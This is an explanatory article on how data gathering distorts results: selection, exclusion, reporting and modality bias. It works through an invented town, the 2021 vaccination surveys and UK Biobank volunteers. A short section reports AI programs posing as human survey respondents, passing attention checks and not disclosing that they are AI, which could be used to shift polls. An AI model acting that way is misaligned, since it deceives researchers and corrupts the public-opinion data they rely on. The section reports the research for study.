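# Selection, exclusion, reporting and modality bias: how the gathering of data distorts what it can show

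## Four ways in which gathering data distorts it

A dataset records people, events or things, and it nearly always leaves some out. A health survey holds answers from a few thousand adults out of millions, and a medical library holds only the trials that somebody wrote up. People who use such collections to learn about something larger can go wrong because the way the records were gathered distorted the data before anyone ran an analysis.

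Statisticians call this kind of distortion bias, meaning an error that pushes results in one direction and does not shrink as more data is gathered in the same way. The word can also mean unfairness towards a group. In *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023) object that writers on AI now mostly use it in that sense, and they return to the older meaning of systematic error. In the older sense, a survey can give a badly biased estimate of back pain without being unfair to anyone.

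The clinical epidemiologist David Sackett listed 56 kinds of bias in 1979. Later lists bring the total to about 150, according to Oxford's Centre for Evidence Based Medicine. Four kinds account for much of what goes wrong while data is being gathered. Selection bias arises when the chance of entering the dataset depends on the thing under study. Exclusion bias arises when a rule or decision removes or bars records that differ from those it keeps. Reporting bias arises because people are more likely to write down or publish some events or results than others. Modality bias arises when the channel, such as writing or speech, changes the answer. In AI research the term also covers a dataset in which one channel alone is enough to work out the answer.

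### From target population to published record

The target population is the whole set of people, events or things about which a dataset should tell us something. *The Complexities of Differential Privacy for Survey Data* (Drechsler and Bailie, 2024) describes how a survey gets from the target population to published results. The target population is usually a concept, such as "all adults in Massachusetts", so the survey's makers need a list of candidates with contact details, called the frame. The frame will lack some people who belong on it and contain some who do not. The makers draw a random sample from the frame and try to reach the people in it, but only some of them answer. Staff then correct errors in the answers, sort free text into categories, fill gaps, and compute and publish the results.

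Selection bias can enter through the list of potential participants or through their decisions about whether to answer. Open Litter Map, a collection of litter photographs that volunteers upload, is an example of the first. Its website and app were at first only in English, so most contributors were in Britain. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski point out that a careless reader could conclude from it that Britain has more litter than India. Modality bias enters when participants answer, since a person may write on a form what they would not tell a stranger. Exclusion bias enters mostly during processing, when staff discard records, though an eligibility rule can have the same effect earlier. Reporting bias enters at the end, when somebody decides what to publish. In datasets without a questionnaire, it can also enter at the start, because someone has to think an event is worth writing down.

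Whether a dataset is biased depends on the population it is meant to represent. Wang, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science*, tallied the participants in two decades of studies that search whole genomes for variants linked to disease. People of European ancestry made up 87% of participants but 9% of the world's population. The data may still represent Europeans very well.

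The same chain applies to the data AI systems learn from. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) uses the survey vocabulary for training sets, on the grounds that a training set is also a sample of some population, even if nobody planned it as one.

### Chance error, bias and the confidence interval

Suppose a fifth of the adults in a large city have back pain, and a researcher picks 1,000 adults from the city by lottery, all of whom answer truthfully. The number with back pain will seldom be exactly 200. One lottery might give 188 and another 213. This difference is called chance error, which can go in either direction and shrinks as the sample grows. The usual formula for its likely size is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of adults with back pain and n is the sample size. For 20% and 1,000 people, that comes to about 2.5 percentage points, and for 4,000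 people it is half as much.

The result plus and minus that amount is a 95% confidence interval. The 95% describes how often intervals calculated this way would contain the true value over very many studies. Any one interval either contains it or does not, so Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, reject the common reading that a given interval has a 95% chance of containing it. The method succeeds that often only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. The researchers must have picked people at random, any losses must also be random, and nobody may have chosen to present the result because of its size. Selection, exclusion and reporting bias each break one of these conditions. Where such biases are present, *P-value, compatibility, and S-value* proposes the name "overconfidence intervals".

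Election polls allow a rare test of these distortions, because the true figure soon comes out. Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, compared 10,443 American polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results. If chance were the only source of error, about 5% of the polls should have missed by more than their theoretical margin, but about 23% did. Pew Research Center likewise says in *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) that the real margin of error is often about double the one pollsters report. Some of the extra error has little to do with how pollsters gather answers, since voters decide late and pollsters misjudge who will turn out. But Pew also lists people whom no pollster could have sampled, groups that respond less than others, and respondents who misreport their opinions, and the published margin includes none of these errors.

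A larger sample does not correct these distortions. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, follow the survey textbooks in measuring total error as the variance, which comes from chance, plus the square of the bias. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of respondents, but the worst-case bias from people who do not answer does not depend on sample size.

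They work this out for a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. Callers tried more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 took part, a response rate of 1.4%. Of those who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of 2.5 points. If one assumes nothing whatever about the people who did not respond, the best estimate becomes 50.1%, give or take 49.3 points, and an unlimited number of respondents would leave the 49.3 where it was. (The two margins are on slightly different scales. On the scale of the 49.3, chance alone would give 1.3.)

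Nobody believes that the 98.6% who did not respond might all back the same candidate, and real polls do far better than that worst case. Dominitz and Manski therefore try milder assumptions. If between 30% and 70% of non-respondents favour Trump, the total error falls to 19.7 points. If his share among them is no higher than among respondents and at most 10 points lower, the error is 5.1 points and the estimate drops below 50%, to 49.5%. The worst-case figure of 49.3 is thus a poor forecast of how far a poll will miss, but it gives a fair idea of how much the estimate depends on the pollster's assumptions about non-respondents.

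### One town, four wrong answers

The town in this example is invented, so each survey can be compared with the truth. It has 10,000 adults, of whom 2,000 (20%) have back pain.

The council posts a questionnaire about back pain to all 10,000 people in the town, 2,000 of whom have it. People with back pain care more about the subject, so 30% of them reply, against 10% of the rest. That makes 600 replies from people in pain and 800 from others, so the survey puts the rate of back pain at 43% when it is really 20%. This is selection bias. In a town ten times the size, with the same rates of back pain and response, the survey would get 14,000 replies and still give 43%, with a narrower confidence interval. A low response rate doesn't bias the figure by itself. If 14% of both groups had replied, the council would have the same 1,400 replies and a figure of 20%.

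Pollsters often try to correct such a sample by weighting it, or counting some records more than others so that its make-up matches the target population's. Weighting by age would help if older people both had more pain and replied more often, but it would not correct for people in pain being more likely to reply than others of the same age.

This time the sample of 1,000 adults is fair and everyone takes part, and 200 of them are in pain. Someone then deletes every form with a blank in it. The form is long and sitting hurts, so half of the people in pain leave a blank, compared with a tenth of the others. That leaves 100 forms from people in pain and 720 from the rest, which gives a rate of 12% instead of 20%. This is exclusion bias, even though the deletion rule doesn't mention back pain. Filling in the blanks may not fix it. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024), a guide to building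 datasets, accepts the practice when blanks fall at random but warns that otherwise it can strengthen existing patterns. In the town, if the blank is the answer about pain itself, filling it in at the rate found on the complete forms gives 12% again.

To illustrate reporting bias, suppose ten clinics each survey 100 people from the same fair sample, and a clinic publishes only if it finds back pain in 25% or more. Their counts are 14, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 26 and 27, which add up to 200 in 1,000, the true rate. Two clinics publish, and anyone who relies on the published record will put the rate at 26.5%, though neither clinic has made a mistake. The bias here depends on chance error. A clinic that surveys 100 people has roughly a 13% chance of reaching 25% by luck, while one that surveyed 1,000 would almost never reach it. Adding more small clinics would not help, since their published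 figures would still average about 27%.

Finally, interviewers ask all 1,000 people the question in person. A quarter of those in pain would tick a box on paper but will not tell an interviewer, so the count is 150, or 15%. Everyone took part, nobody deleted any data and the full result was published, so the only bias left is modality bias.

| Bias | Records behind the figure | In pain, by the records | Share | 95% confidence interval |
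|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 1,400 | 600 | 43% | 40.3% to 45.4% |
| Exclusion | 820 | 100 | 12% | 10.0% to 14.4% |
| Reporting | 200 | 53 | 26.5% | 20.4% to 32.6% |
| Modality | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 12.8% to 17.2% |

None of the intervals contains 20%, though the clinics come close.

Real datasets go through all the stages, and the errors can cancel. If 30% of the town's adults who are in pain and 10% of the others agree to an interview, the sample has 600 people in pain and 800 others. If the deletion rule then removes half of the first group and a tenth of the second, 300 and 720 remain. If a quarter of the 300 conceal their pain, the estimate is 225 out of 1,020, or 22%, and its confidence interval contains the true figure of 20%. Replacing the interviewers with paper forms would remove the concealment but raise the estimate to 29%, because the other two errors would remain.

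### Rival names

Other writers divide these biases differently. *What Does Information Science Offer for Data Science Research?* (2025), a review of writing on data ethics, notes that authors use different names for the same bias, such as "sampling bias" and "selection bias".

Epidemiologists use "selection bias" most broadly. Delgado-Rodríguez and Llorca, in a 2004 glossary, define it as the error that arises when the people in a study do not represent the target population, and they say it can arise at any stage. They include non-response (when people invited to take part do not), patients who drop out, records that an analysis skips because something is missing and, in literature reviews, studies that were never published. *Catalogue of bias* (2018) also calls the loss of drop-outs a type of selection bias. Researchers who study causes further distinguish selection that creates a false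 link between two things from selection that only changes the strength of a real one. The glossary defines "exclusion bias" narrowly, as the error that arises when researchers exclude people with some illness from one side of a comparison but not the other. This error once made a blood-pressure drug look like a cause of breast cancer.

A good argument for the broad usage is that, in the invented town, the same formula describes the distortion whether the missing people stayed silent or a clerk threw away their forms. If a is the fraction of people in pain who end up in the data and b is the fraction of everyone else who do, the survey's figure is 0.2a / (0.2a + 0.8b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 that is 43%, and with a = 0.5 and b = 0.9 it is 12%.

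Machine-learning guides classify these biases differently. Google's course for developers splits selection bias into coverage, non-response and sampling bias, and has no entry for deletion. When such guides mention exclusion bias, they tend to mean bias from data cleaning. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* warns that dropping records with missing values can cause it. *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* (2020) also places it in the cleaning stage, but includes failing to delete records that should be removed. Medical writers on AI use the term differently. *Health Equity and Ethical Considerations in Using Artificial Intelligence* uses it to mean that whole groups are missing from collection and analysis. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* includes missing groups, the epidemiologists' lopsided comparison, and choices such as excluding chest X-rays taken on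 portable machines, whose patients are likely to be sicker.

"Reporting bias" has two senses, one about what people tell or record and one about what researchers publish. Catalog of Bias' *Reporting biases* compares definitions of the term. The *Dictionary of Epidemiology* covers both senses, including patients who suppress part of their medical history and the suppression of study results. The *Cochrane Handbook*, a manual for people who review medical evidence, applies the term only to research findings. Delgado-Rodríguez and Llorca apply it only to participants, such as drinkers who understate how much they drink. Google uses it for a mismatch between how often something appears in a dataset and how often it occurs in the world, which arises because people record what is unusual or memorable. For example, book reviews come mostly from readers who loved or hated the book, although most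 readers were lukewarm.

Reporting bias here covers both the recording of events and the publishing of results, as long as the distortion arises because some events or results are more likely than others to be recorded or published. A drinker who understates their drinking to an interviewer but would have been honest on a paper questionnaire counts under modality bias, because a different way of asking would have produced an honest answer.

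Survey researchers usually call that a mode effect. In AI, "modality bias" more often describes a test that can be solved using one channel alone. *Text Takes Over* (2025) examines two datasets for recognising a speaker's intention from words, voice and video. Over 90% of the samples needed the text for a correct answer, and a language model given only the text beat most of the systems that also used sound and pictures. *Unveiling Modality Bias* (2025) cites a collection of questions about music videos, including whether the sound matches the instrument on screen. More than 90% of the answers to that question are "yes", so a system could score above 90% on it without using the sound. The term can also describe a model rather than a dataset. *MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias* (2025) uses it for the tendency of models that handle text and images together to rely on the text.

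Here selection bias concerns who or what enters, including non-response, and exclusion bias concerns what a rule or decision removes or bars. The distinction matters in practice because deleted records once existed, and often still do, along with the rule that removed them. In the town, a second researcher could fetch the 180 deleted forms and recover the 20% figure if they contain answers about pain. Even if nobody reads the forms, the true share in the sample must lie between 10% and 28%. The 8,600 adults who ignored the council's questionnaire left no answers to recover. The replies alone are compatible with any figure from 6% to 92%, and narrowing that range takes outside information or another survey. Drop-outs can involve both biases. A patient's decision to leave a trial is a matter of selection, but the researchers' decision not to count that patient in the results is an exclusion.

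## Selection bias in an average: the US vaccination surveys of 2021

People who don't answer a survey leave no data, so its makers seldom find out how far off their results are. Covid-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception. In early 2021 several organisations were asking samples of adults whether they had had a dose, while state and local offices were sending counts of doses to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of the surveys with the CDC's figures. By mid-May, the survey with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, while one with about 1,000 responses per round overestimated it by 4.

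### Three surveys and an official count

Facebook and the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University ran the largest survey. Each day Facebook showed an invitation to a random sample of its active users. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey drew households at random from the government's address list and contacted them by text message or email, so it missed the fifth of addresses for which the Bureau had neither a mobile number nor an email address. The news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos used a standing panel, which Ipsos recruits from a random sample of postal addresses. Ipsos gives a tablet and internet access to members who have none. People answered all three surveys online.

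| | Facebook survey | Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 250,000 a week | 75,000 a round | 1,000 a round |
| Invitees who took part | about 1% | 6% to 8% | about 50% |
| Main weighting variables | age, gender, state | age, sex, state, education, race | age, gender, race, education, region, income, party |
| Overestimate by mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

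The 50% for Axios-Ipsos counts only people already on the panel, so it ignores everyone who declined to join.

For 250,000 answers, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. The Facebook survey's confidence intervals were therefore too narrow to see on a graph, and they were far from the CDC's figure. The Household Pulse's intervals missed that figure in almost every round, while ten of the eleven Axios-Ipsos intervals contained it.

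The CDC's count also had errors, because reports came in late. For one day in April, later reports raised the original figure by about 6%. Bradley and colleagues therefore reran their analysis assuming the count was off by up to 10% of its value. In mid-May, when about 60% of adults had had a dose, a 10% error would be about 6 percentage points, too little to explain an error of 14 or 17 points. Small surveys can be inaccurate too, since two of three other small to medium-sized online surveys they checked also missed the CDC's figure.

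### What weighting corrected

The Household Pulse survey of late March illustrates simple demographic weighting. People with a postgraduate degree were 26% of its respondents, and people with no education beyond high school were 14%. The Census Bureau's weights changed those shares to 13% and 39%, close to their shares of the adult population, so in effect each postgraduate counted half and each person in the high-school group counted 2.8 times. Because 67% of the postgraduates had received a dose, compared with 39% of the high-school group, weighting by education lowers the estimate from roughly 52% to roughly 47%. The CDC's figure had been 35% a week earlier.

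Most of the error remained after weighting. As with back pain in the invented town, weights cannot correct for vaccinated people being more likely to respond than unvaccinated people of the same age and education.

The makers of the Facebook survey corrected their sample less. They weighted each user by the inverse of that user's estimated chance of taking part, then weighted by age, gender and state. They did not weight by education, so the high-school group was still only 21% of the weighted sample.

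Better weights would have helped only a little. Bradley and colleagues took the Axios-Ipsos answers from one round in March and weighted them by age and gender alone, as Facebook had. The estimate rose from 36% to 37%. The CDC figure was 35%, and the Facebook survey's estimate was 46%. They also dropped the 21 respondents to whom Ipsos had given internet access, only 19% of whom had had a dose, and the estimate rose by half a point. Most of the gap between the surveys must therefore come from something else. Bradley and colleagues suspect political party and rural residence, both of which are associated with vaccination. Neither of the two big surveys asked about party, and census agencies are not allowed to.

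### Meng's identity

In 2018 the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng, a co-author of the vaccination study, split the error of any sample average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the number of people in the target population and n is the number whose answers are in the data. σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the answer across the population, which measures how much people's answers differ. For a yes-or-no question it equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the true share of "yes". It is largest, at 0.5, when the population is evenly split.

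The remaining factor, ρ (rho), is Meng's "data defect correlation". It is the correlation between two numbers, taken over everybody in the population, including those who never answered. The first number is 1 if a person's true answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The second is 1 if the data contains their answer and 0 if it doesn't. The correlation is zero when people who would say "yes" are as likely to be in the data as people who would say "no", and positive when they are more likely.

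The identity is algebra, so it holds however the sample was gathered. Let f = n/N be the fraction of the population in the data. The sample average is the population average of (answer × presence), divided by f. The difference between the sample average and the true average is the covariance of answer and presence, divided by f. That covariance is their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations, or ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f turns the last factor into √((1 − f)/f), which equals √((N − n)/n).

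For the Facebook survey in mid-May, N was about 255 million, n about 250,000 and the error 0.17. The square-root factor was therefore about 32, and σ was close to 0.5, so ρ was about 0.17/(32 × 0.5), or 0.011.

The Facebook survey's correlation of 0.011 is small, but it is some 170 times the size typical of a random sample from a population this large, which is about 1/√N, or 0.00006. For the survey to give 77% when the truth was 60%, vaccinated adults must have been about 2.2 times as well represented in the results as unvaccinated ones, assuming that everyone answered truthfully. In the invented town, where people with back pain were three times as likely to reply as people without it, ρ was 0.23 and the error 23 points. The town's ρ is much larger but its error is not, because 14% of the town replied, while only 0.1% of American adults answered the Facebook survey in any one week.

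The effective sample size is the size of the simple random sample that would be as accurate as the data in hand. A random sample of m people typically misses by σ/√m. Setting that equal to the Facebook survey's error of 0.17, with σ = 0.5, gives m = 0.25/0.0289, or about 9. Bradley and colleagues, who also allow for the weights, get fewer than 10 for April. The same calculation for the 4.2-point error of Axios-Ipsos gives about 140. The Axios-Ipsos survey was more accurate because Ipsos had worked to recruit a mixed panel and half of the panel members took part when asked, whereas only about one in a hundred of the Facebook users who saw an invitation responded.

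That last calculation does not use the survey's own size, n. An effective sample size of 9 is just the observed error expressed as a number of people, and neither it nor ρ could have been calculated without the CDC's count.

Meng called the problem with such surveys the big data paradox: "the larger the data size, the surer we fool ourselves". The Facebook survey's error was more than 80 times its conventional margin. Bradley and colleagues write that a large sample magnifies the impact of bias. As in the invented town, more answers of the same kind leave the error unchanged and only narrow the margin.

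The best-known precedent is from 1936, when the American magazine *Literary Digest* posted about ten million mock ballots, largely to people on lists of telephone subscribers and car owners. It got some 2.4 million back and forecast that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who had about 41% of the returned ballots. Roosevelt won with about 61% of the vote, and an error of 20 points gives an effective sample size of about six. In 1988 the political scientist Peverill Squire used a 1937 Gallup survey to conclude that both the lists and non-response had contributed to the error. The lists are the usual explanation, since owners of telephones and cars during the Depression were richer than average and less likely to support Roosevelt. But about three-quarters of the people who got a ballot never sent it back, and Squire concluded that the magazine would at least have picked the right winner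 if everyone had replied.

### The designers' reply

Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who ran the Facebook survey at Carnegie Mellon, accept that it overestimated vaccination. In *Big data, big problems* (2021), they argue that they started it in April 2020 to catch sudden local rises in symptoms, not to estimate a national percentage. Catching those rises takes new answers every day from many cities and counties, and a bias that stays roughly constant does little to hide them. For much of the pandemic, the share of respondents who knew somebody ill nearby rose and fell with the states' reported cases.

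Reinhart and Tibshirani make a similar case for ranking the states by vaccination rate, which a government might do to decide where to send help. The measure is the Kendall correlation, which compares the order of every pair of states in the survey with their order in the CDC data. It is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. In late March it was only 0.31 for the Facebook survey, so about two pairs in three were in the right order, when guessing would give one in two. By May it was 0.78, or nearly nine pairs in ten. Reinhart and Tibshirani were answering an earlier draft of the vaccination study, which had only the March ranking. The later version has both.

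They say the March result was poor because the states were hard to rank then. Only older people, health workers and some other groups could get a dose, so all the states had similar rates. In simulations, a random sample needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well as the Facebook survey did that week, and one of 20,000 would barely have reached a correlation of 0.5. By summer, a random sample needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to match the survey. Nine people could not rank fifty states, so the effective sample size of 9 applies to the national percentage, not the ranking. This argument is sound, but the March ranking was still a poor basis for allocating doses.

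The case for using the survey to track change over time is weaker. Reinhart and Tibshirani give a simple model in which people's willingness to answer never changes. Half the population is twice as likely to get vaccinated as the other half, and four times as likely to answer the survey. The survey's figure is then always 1.2 times the true one. When 10% of people have had a dose it gives 12%, and when 60% have, it gives 72%, so the error grows from 2 points to 12. A growing error therefore doesn't by itself show that the data are deteriorating, as Bradley and colleagues concede. But in the model the survey also overstates every rise by a fifth. This undercuts the advice given at the survey's launch, which was that errors would stay about the same over short periods and so cancel out when analysts compared one date with another.

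Real data agree with the model rather well. In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) checked the Facebook survey's estimates of week-to-week change from February to mid-May 2021. The typical error was 0.7 points, against 13 points for the percentage itself, and the effective sample size rose from 15 to about 10,000. But the true figure was rising by only three or four points a week, so an error of 0.7 is about a fifth of the weekly change, and thirteen such errors in a row add up to nine points. The survey did better at comparing men and women, showing women ahead by 5 points when the real gap was 7.

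Reinhart and Tibshirani's other objection is that ρ, as Bradley and colleagues compute it, reflects wrong answers as well as unrepresentative respondents. Meng's identity assumes that people answer correctly, but Bradley and colleagues compute ρ from the whole error. Reinhart and Tibshirani give two extreme examples for a population in which half the people have had a dose. In one, the sample is perfectly random, but the interviewer is so intimidating that everyone claims to be vaccinated, which makes the computed ρ large. In the other, only vaccinated people respond, but half of them misread the question and say "no". The survey gives the correct 50%, so ρ comes out near zero even though no unvaccinated person took part.

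The objection matters because the surveys used different questions. Facebook and the Census Bureau asked people directly whether they had had a vaccine. Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. An unvaccinated person who was embarrassed to say "no" could mention a vaccinated relative instead. Reinhart and Tibshirani raise this only as a possibility, because nobody had tested both wordings on the same sample. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that false answers make ρ a general index of error rather than a correlation. The effective sample size is still valid, because it only expresses the error in another unit, but the objection rules out any claim that selection caused the whole 17 points.

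There is good evidence that selection caused much of the error. Andridge (2023), in *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias*, estimated vaccination from the two big surveys without using the CDC's count. The method first predicts each respondent's chance of having had a dose from age, gender, education and race. Census data give the average prediction for the whole population, and the difference from the respondents' average shows how unrepresentative the sample is on those traits. The analyst must then assume how far the decision to respond depends on vaccination itself. At one extreme it depends only on the predicted chance, and at the other only on whether the person has actually had a dose. Varying the assumption between these extremes gives a range of estimates.

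The range included the CDC's figure in every round of both surveys, whereas the surveys' own intervals included it only twice in total. The middle of the range was close to the truth throughout for the Facebook survey, but too low in the early rounds for the Household Pulse. The ranges are wide, and they assume that everyone answered truthfully, which they cannot confirm. Still, anyone could have calculated them in 2021 from figures already available and learned that both surveys' estimates were too high.

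### India and Germany

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison in India between May and September 2021. Facebook's survey there got about 25,000 answers a week, and the polling organisation CVoter interviewed about 2,700 people a week by telephone. The average share of adults with a first dose over the period was 35% in official records, 49% in CVoter's survey and 71% in Facebook's. The Facebook survey's typical effective sample size was 2.

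The Facebook survey's Indian respondents were 84% male, and 74% had been to college, compared with 13% of Indian adults. Weighting reduced the male share only to 66%, when it should have been 52%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the weighting fell short because Facebook took age and gender from users' profiles, and people in India often share accounts or misstate their gender.

Yang and colleagues infer that selection bias was worse in the United States than in India because the American ρ was about twice as large. This is doubtful, because ρ has to be small when a survey reaches only one adult in tens of thousands, however lopsided the response. By the measure used earlier, and again assuming that people answered truthfully, vaccinated Indians were between four and five times as well represented as unvaccinated ones, while the ratio was about 1.6 over a comparable stage of the American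 campaign.

CVoter's 14-point error shows that careful surveys can also be far off. CVoter called a random sample, and 55% of the people it asked took part. After weighting, the sample matched the census on age, gender, education and rural share, but the effective sample size was still only about 9.

Many more surveys are available from Germany. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) compared the national public health institute's records with academic surveys from 2021 and 2022 that asked about vaccination. For people aged 18 to 59, 29 of the 34 surveys differed from the records by more than chance would explain, with 24 too high and 5 too low. The errors ranged from 10.7 points below the records to 17.8 above, and half of the surveys were off by more than about 10 points.

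Most of the underestimates came early, with seven of the eight surveys that started between February and June 2021 putting vaccination too low. Germany was then giving doses first to old people, the seriously ill, care-home residents and staff, and people in certain occupations. Von Glasenapp attributes the early errors to the trouble general surveys have reaching many of these people, which left the samples with too many adults who were not yet allowed a dose. Once everyone could have one, the people missing from the samples were more often those who didn't want it, and 23 of the 26 later surveys came out too high. If this is right, pollsters could not have used the errors in the earlier surveys to correct the later ones.

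False answers probably played a part here too. Von Glasenapp cites a German survey experiment in which social pressure made some unvaccinated people say they had received a dose. The official records were also probably somewhat low because some company doctors and medical practices did not report every dose, so part of the apparent overestimate may not be real.

Weighting improved 18 of the 23 surveys for which the comparison was possible, but only reduced the average error from 11 points to 9. Surveys that drew a random sample and let people respond in more than one way, for example on paper or online, did best, with an average error of 4 points. Some online surveys of volunteers were very accurate and others were among the worst, with no sign in advance of which would be accurate.

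### Answers from AI programs

A survey can also go wrong by including respondents from outside the target population, and some of these may now be computer programs. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, and warned that someone could use such programs to shift a poll. The evidence so far on how often programs answer surveys is reassuring. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found likely non-human text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve survey companies, though in about 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood pointed out that the survey company Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detector, which outside researchers cannot test. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues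 (2026), two of whom have worked for or advised Prolific, object in *Reply to Westwood* that passing a survey's checks once is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that monitors its members. They also distinguish programs that answer alone from people who ask a chatbot for help. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved*, studied the second group by matching workers' donated ChatGPT histories to 712,930 paid submissions. About 1% involved AI help, with no detectable rise in more than three years, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those cases. Donated histories would not reveal an operator running fake accounts. In the experiments in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), AI agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer, but Westwood's program, instructed to pose as a person,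 did not.

Mercer (2026) reports in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that removing suspect respondents generally improves online polls that anyone can join, but that no single method does so reliably. Some researchers deliberately use AI respondents as a cheap substitute for people. Smith (2026) found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that AI respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal.

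## Selection bias in a correlation: the volunteers of UK Biobank

The vaccination surveys got a percentage wrong, but medical researchers often care more about relationships, such as whether people who exercise live longer. A study with too few smokers may still find that smokers die earlier than non-smokers, and by about the right margin. But when both factors being studied affect who takes part, selection can weaken a real relationship, reverse it or create one that doesn't exist.

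Much of the evidence comes from UK Biobank, a British collection of health records, measurements and DNA from about 500,000 volunteers. Between 2006 and 2010 it invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived near one of its 22 assessment centres, and 5.5% of them took part. By 2023 researchers had used its data in more than 3,200 published papers.

### How taking part can create a link

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, half are well educated and half are healthy. Education and health are unrelated, so there are 250 people in each of the four combinations. A study invites everybody, and 20% of those who are both educated and healthy accept, compared with 10% of those who are only one of the two and 2% of those who are neither.

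| | Invited | Accept | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educated and healthy | 250 | 20% | 50 |
| Educated, not healthy | 250 | 10% | 25 |
| Healthy, not educated | 250 | 10% | 25 |
| Neither | 250 | 2% | 5 |

Of the 75 educated participants, 50 (67%) are healthy, compared with 25 (83%) of the 30 other participants. A researcher who had data only on the participants would conclude that education damages health.

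The less educated participants look so healthy because few people without education joined unless they were healthy, while educated people were fairly likely to join even in poor health. Participation here is a collider, a variable that two others influence. Sampling only some of a collider's values can make those two variables look related. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, illustrate this with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. The coins don't affect each other, but someone who hears the bell and sees a tail knows that the other coin landed heads.

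The odds ratio measures how far selection has distorted the relationship. It is the odds of something in one group divided by the odds in another, and 1 means no association. Among all 1,000 people the odds of being healthy are even in both groups, so the ratio is 1. Among participants they are 50 to 25 for the educated and 25 to 5 for the rest, and 2 divided by 5 is 0.4. The same number comes straight from the acceptance rates:

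(20% × 2%) / (10% × 10%) = 0.4

Whatever the odds ratio is in the population, selection multiplies it by this factor.

The factor is 1 when education raises the chance of taking part by the same proportion for healthy and unhealthy people. Suppose half of the people who are both educated and healthy had accepted, so that education multiplied the chance by five in both groups. The study would then have 125 educated, healthy participants, and 83% of participants would be healthy whether they were educated or not. It would greatly overestimate how common good health is, since the true figure is 50%, but it would correctly find no link with education. An unrepresentative sample can therefore give the right relationship, but only if people's reasons for joining combine in this way.

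Statisticians also call this effect Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, whose *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946) described it using the example of diabetes and cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. A hospital patient who doesn't have diabetes must be there for some other reason, such as cholecystitis. Cholecystitis will therefore be more common among the patients without diabetes than in the general population, and diabetes can appear to protect against it.

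Collider bias may also explain why obesity, which raises the death rate in the population as a whole, often appears to lower it among people with chronic diseases. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* mentions this as a suggested explanation. For example, obesity is one cause of heart disease, so a heart patient who isn't obese is more likely to have become ill from something else, which may be more dangerous.

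### The volunteers and the census

Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, checked Biobank against the 2011 census, which had a response rate of 95%. They took a random 5% of the census records and kept people of the right age who lived within range of an assessment centre. These 687,491 people represented everyone Biobank had invited.

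In the census sample 9.3% of people reported poor health, compared with 4.4% of Biobank's participants, who were on average three and a half years older. The volunteers were also more likely to be white, to have a degree and to own their homes.

Van Alten and colleagues then compared 21 relationships between pairs of characteristics in Biobank and the census, and all differed by far more than chance could explain. For example, people in poor health were about 50 percentage points less likely than others to have paid work in the census, but only 30 points less likely in Biobank.

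Two of the relationships had the wrong sign in Biobank. People born before 1950 were about 5 percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health in the census, but about half a point less likely in Biobank. If people answered both questionnaires in the same way, the odds-ratio rule implies that poor health reduced participation by a larger proportion among older people than among younger ones. Women live longer than men, and in the census they were about a point more likely than men to have been born before 1950, but in Biobank they were 2.5 points less likely.

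### Weighting by the chance of taking part

Inverse probability weighting can undo the distortion if a researcher knows how likely each participant was to join. It gives each participant a weight of 1 divided by that probability. In the invented study, someone who is both educated and healthy had a 20% chance of joining and so counts as 5 people. Someone who is only educated or only healthy counts as 10, and someone who is neither counts as 50. The four groups of 50, 25, 25 and 5 participants then represent 250 people each, and the false link disappears.

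No one knew those chances for Biobank, so van Alten and colleagues estimated them. They combined the volunteers with the census sample and fitted a model to predict which of the two each person came from. The model used characteristics that both sources had recorded in the same or similar words: year of birth, sex, ethnicity, education, employment, region, housing, number of cars, health, and whether the person lived alone. It began with a term for every category and every pair of categories, 4,820 in all, and a statistical procedure discarded those that added little. Volunteers who resembled the people who had not taken part got larger weights than those who were typical of Biobank.

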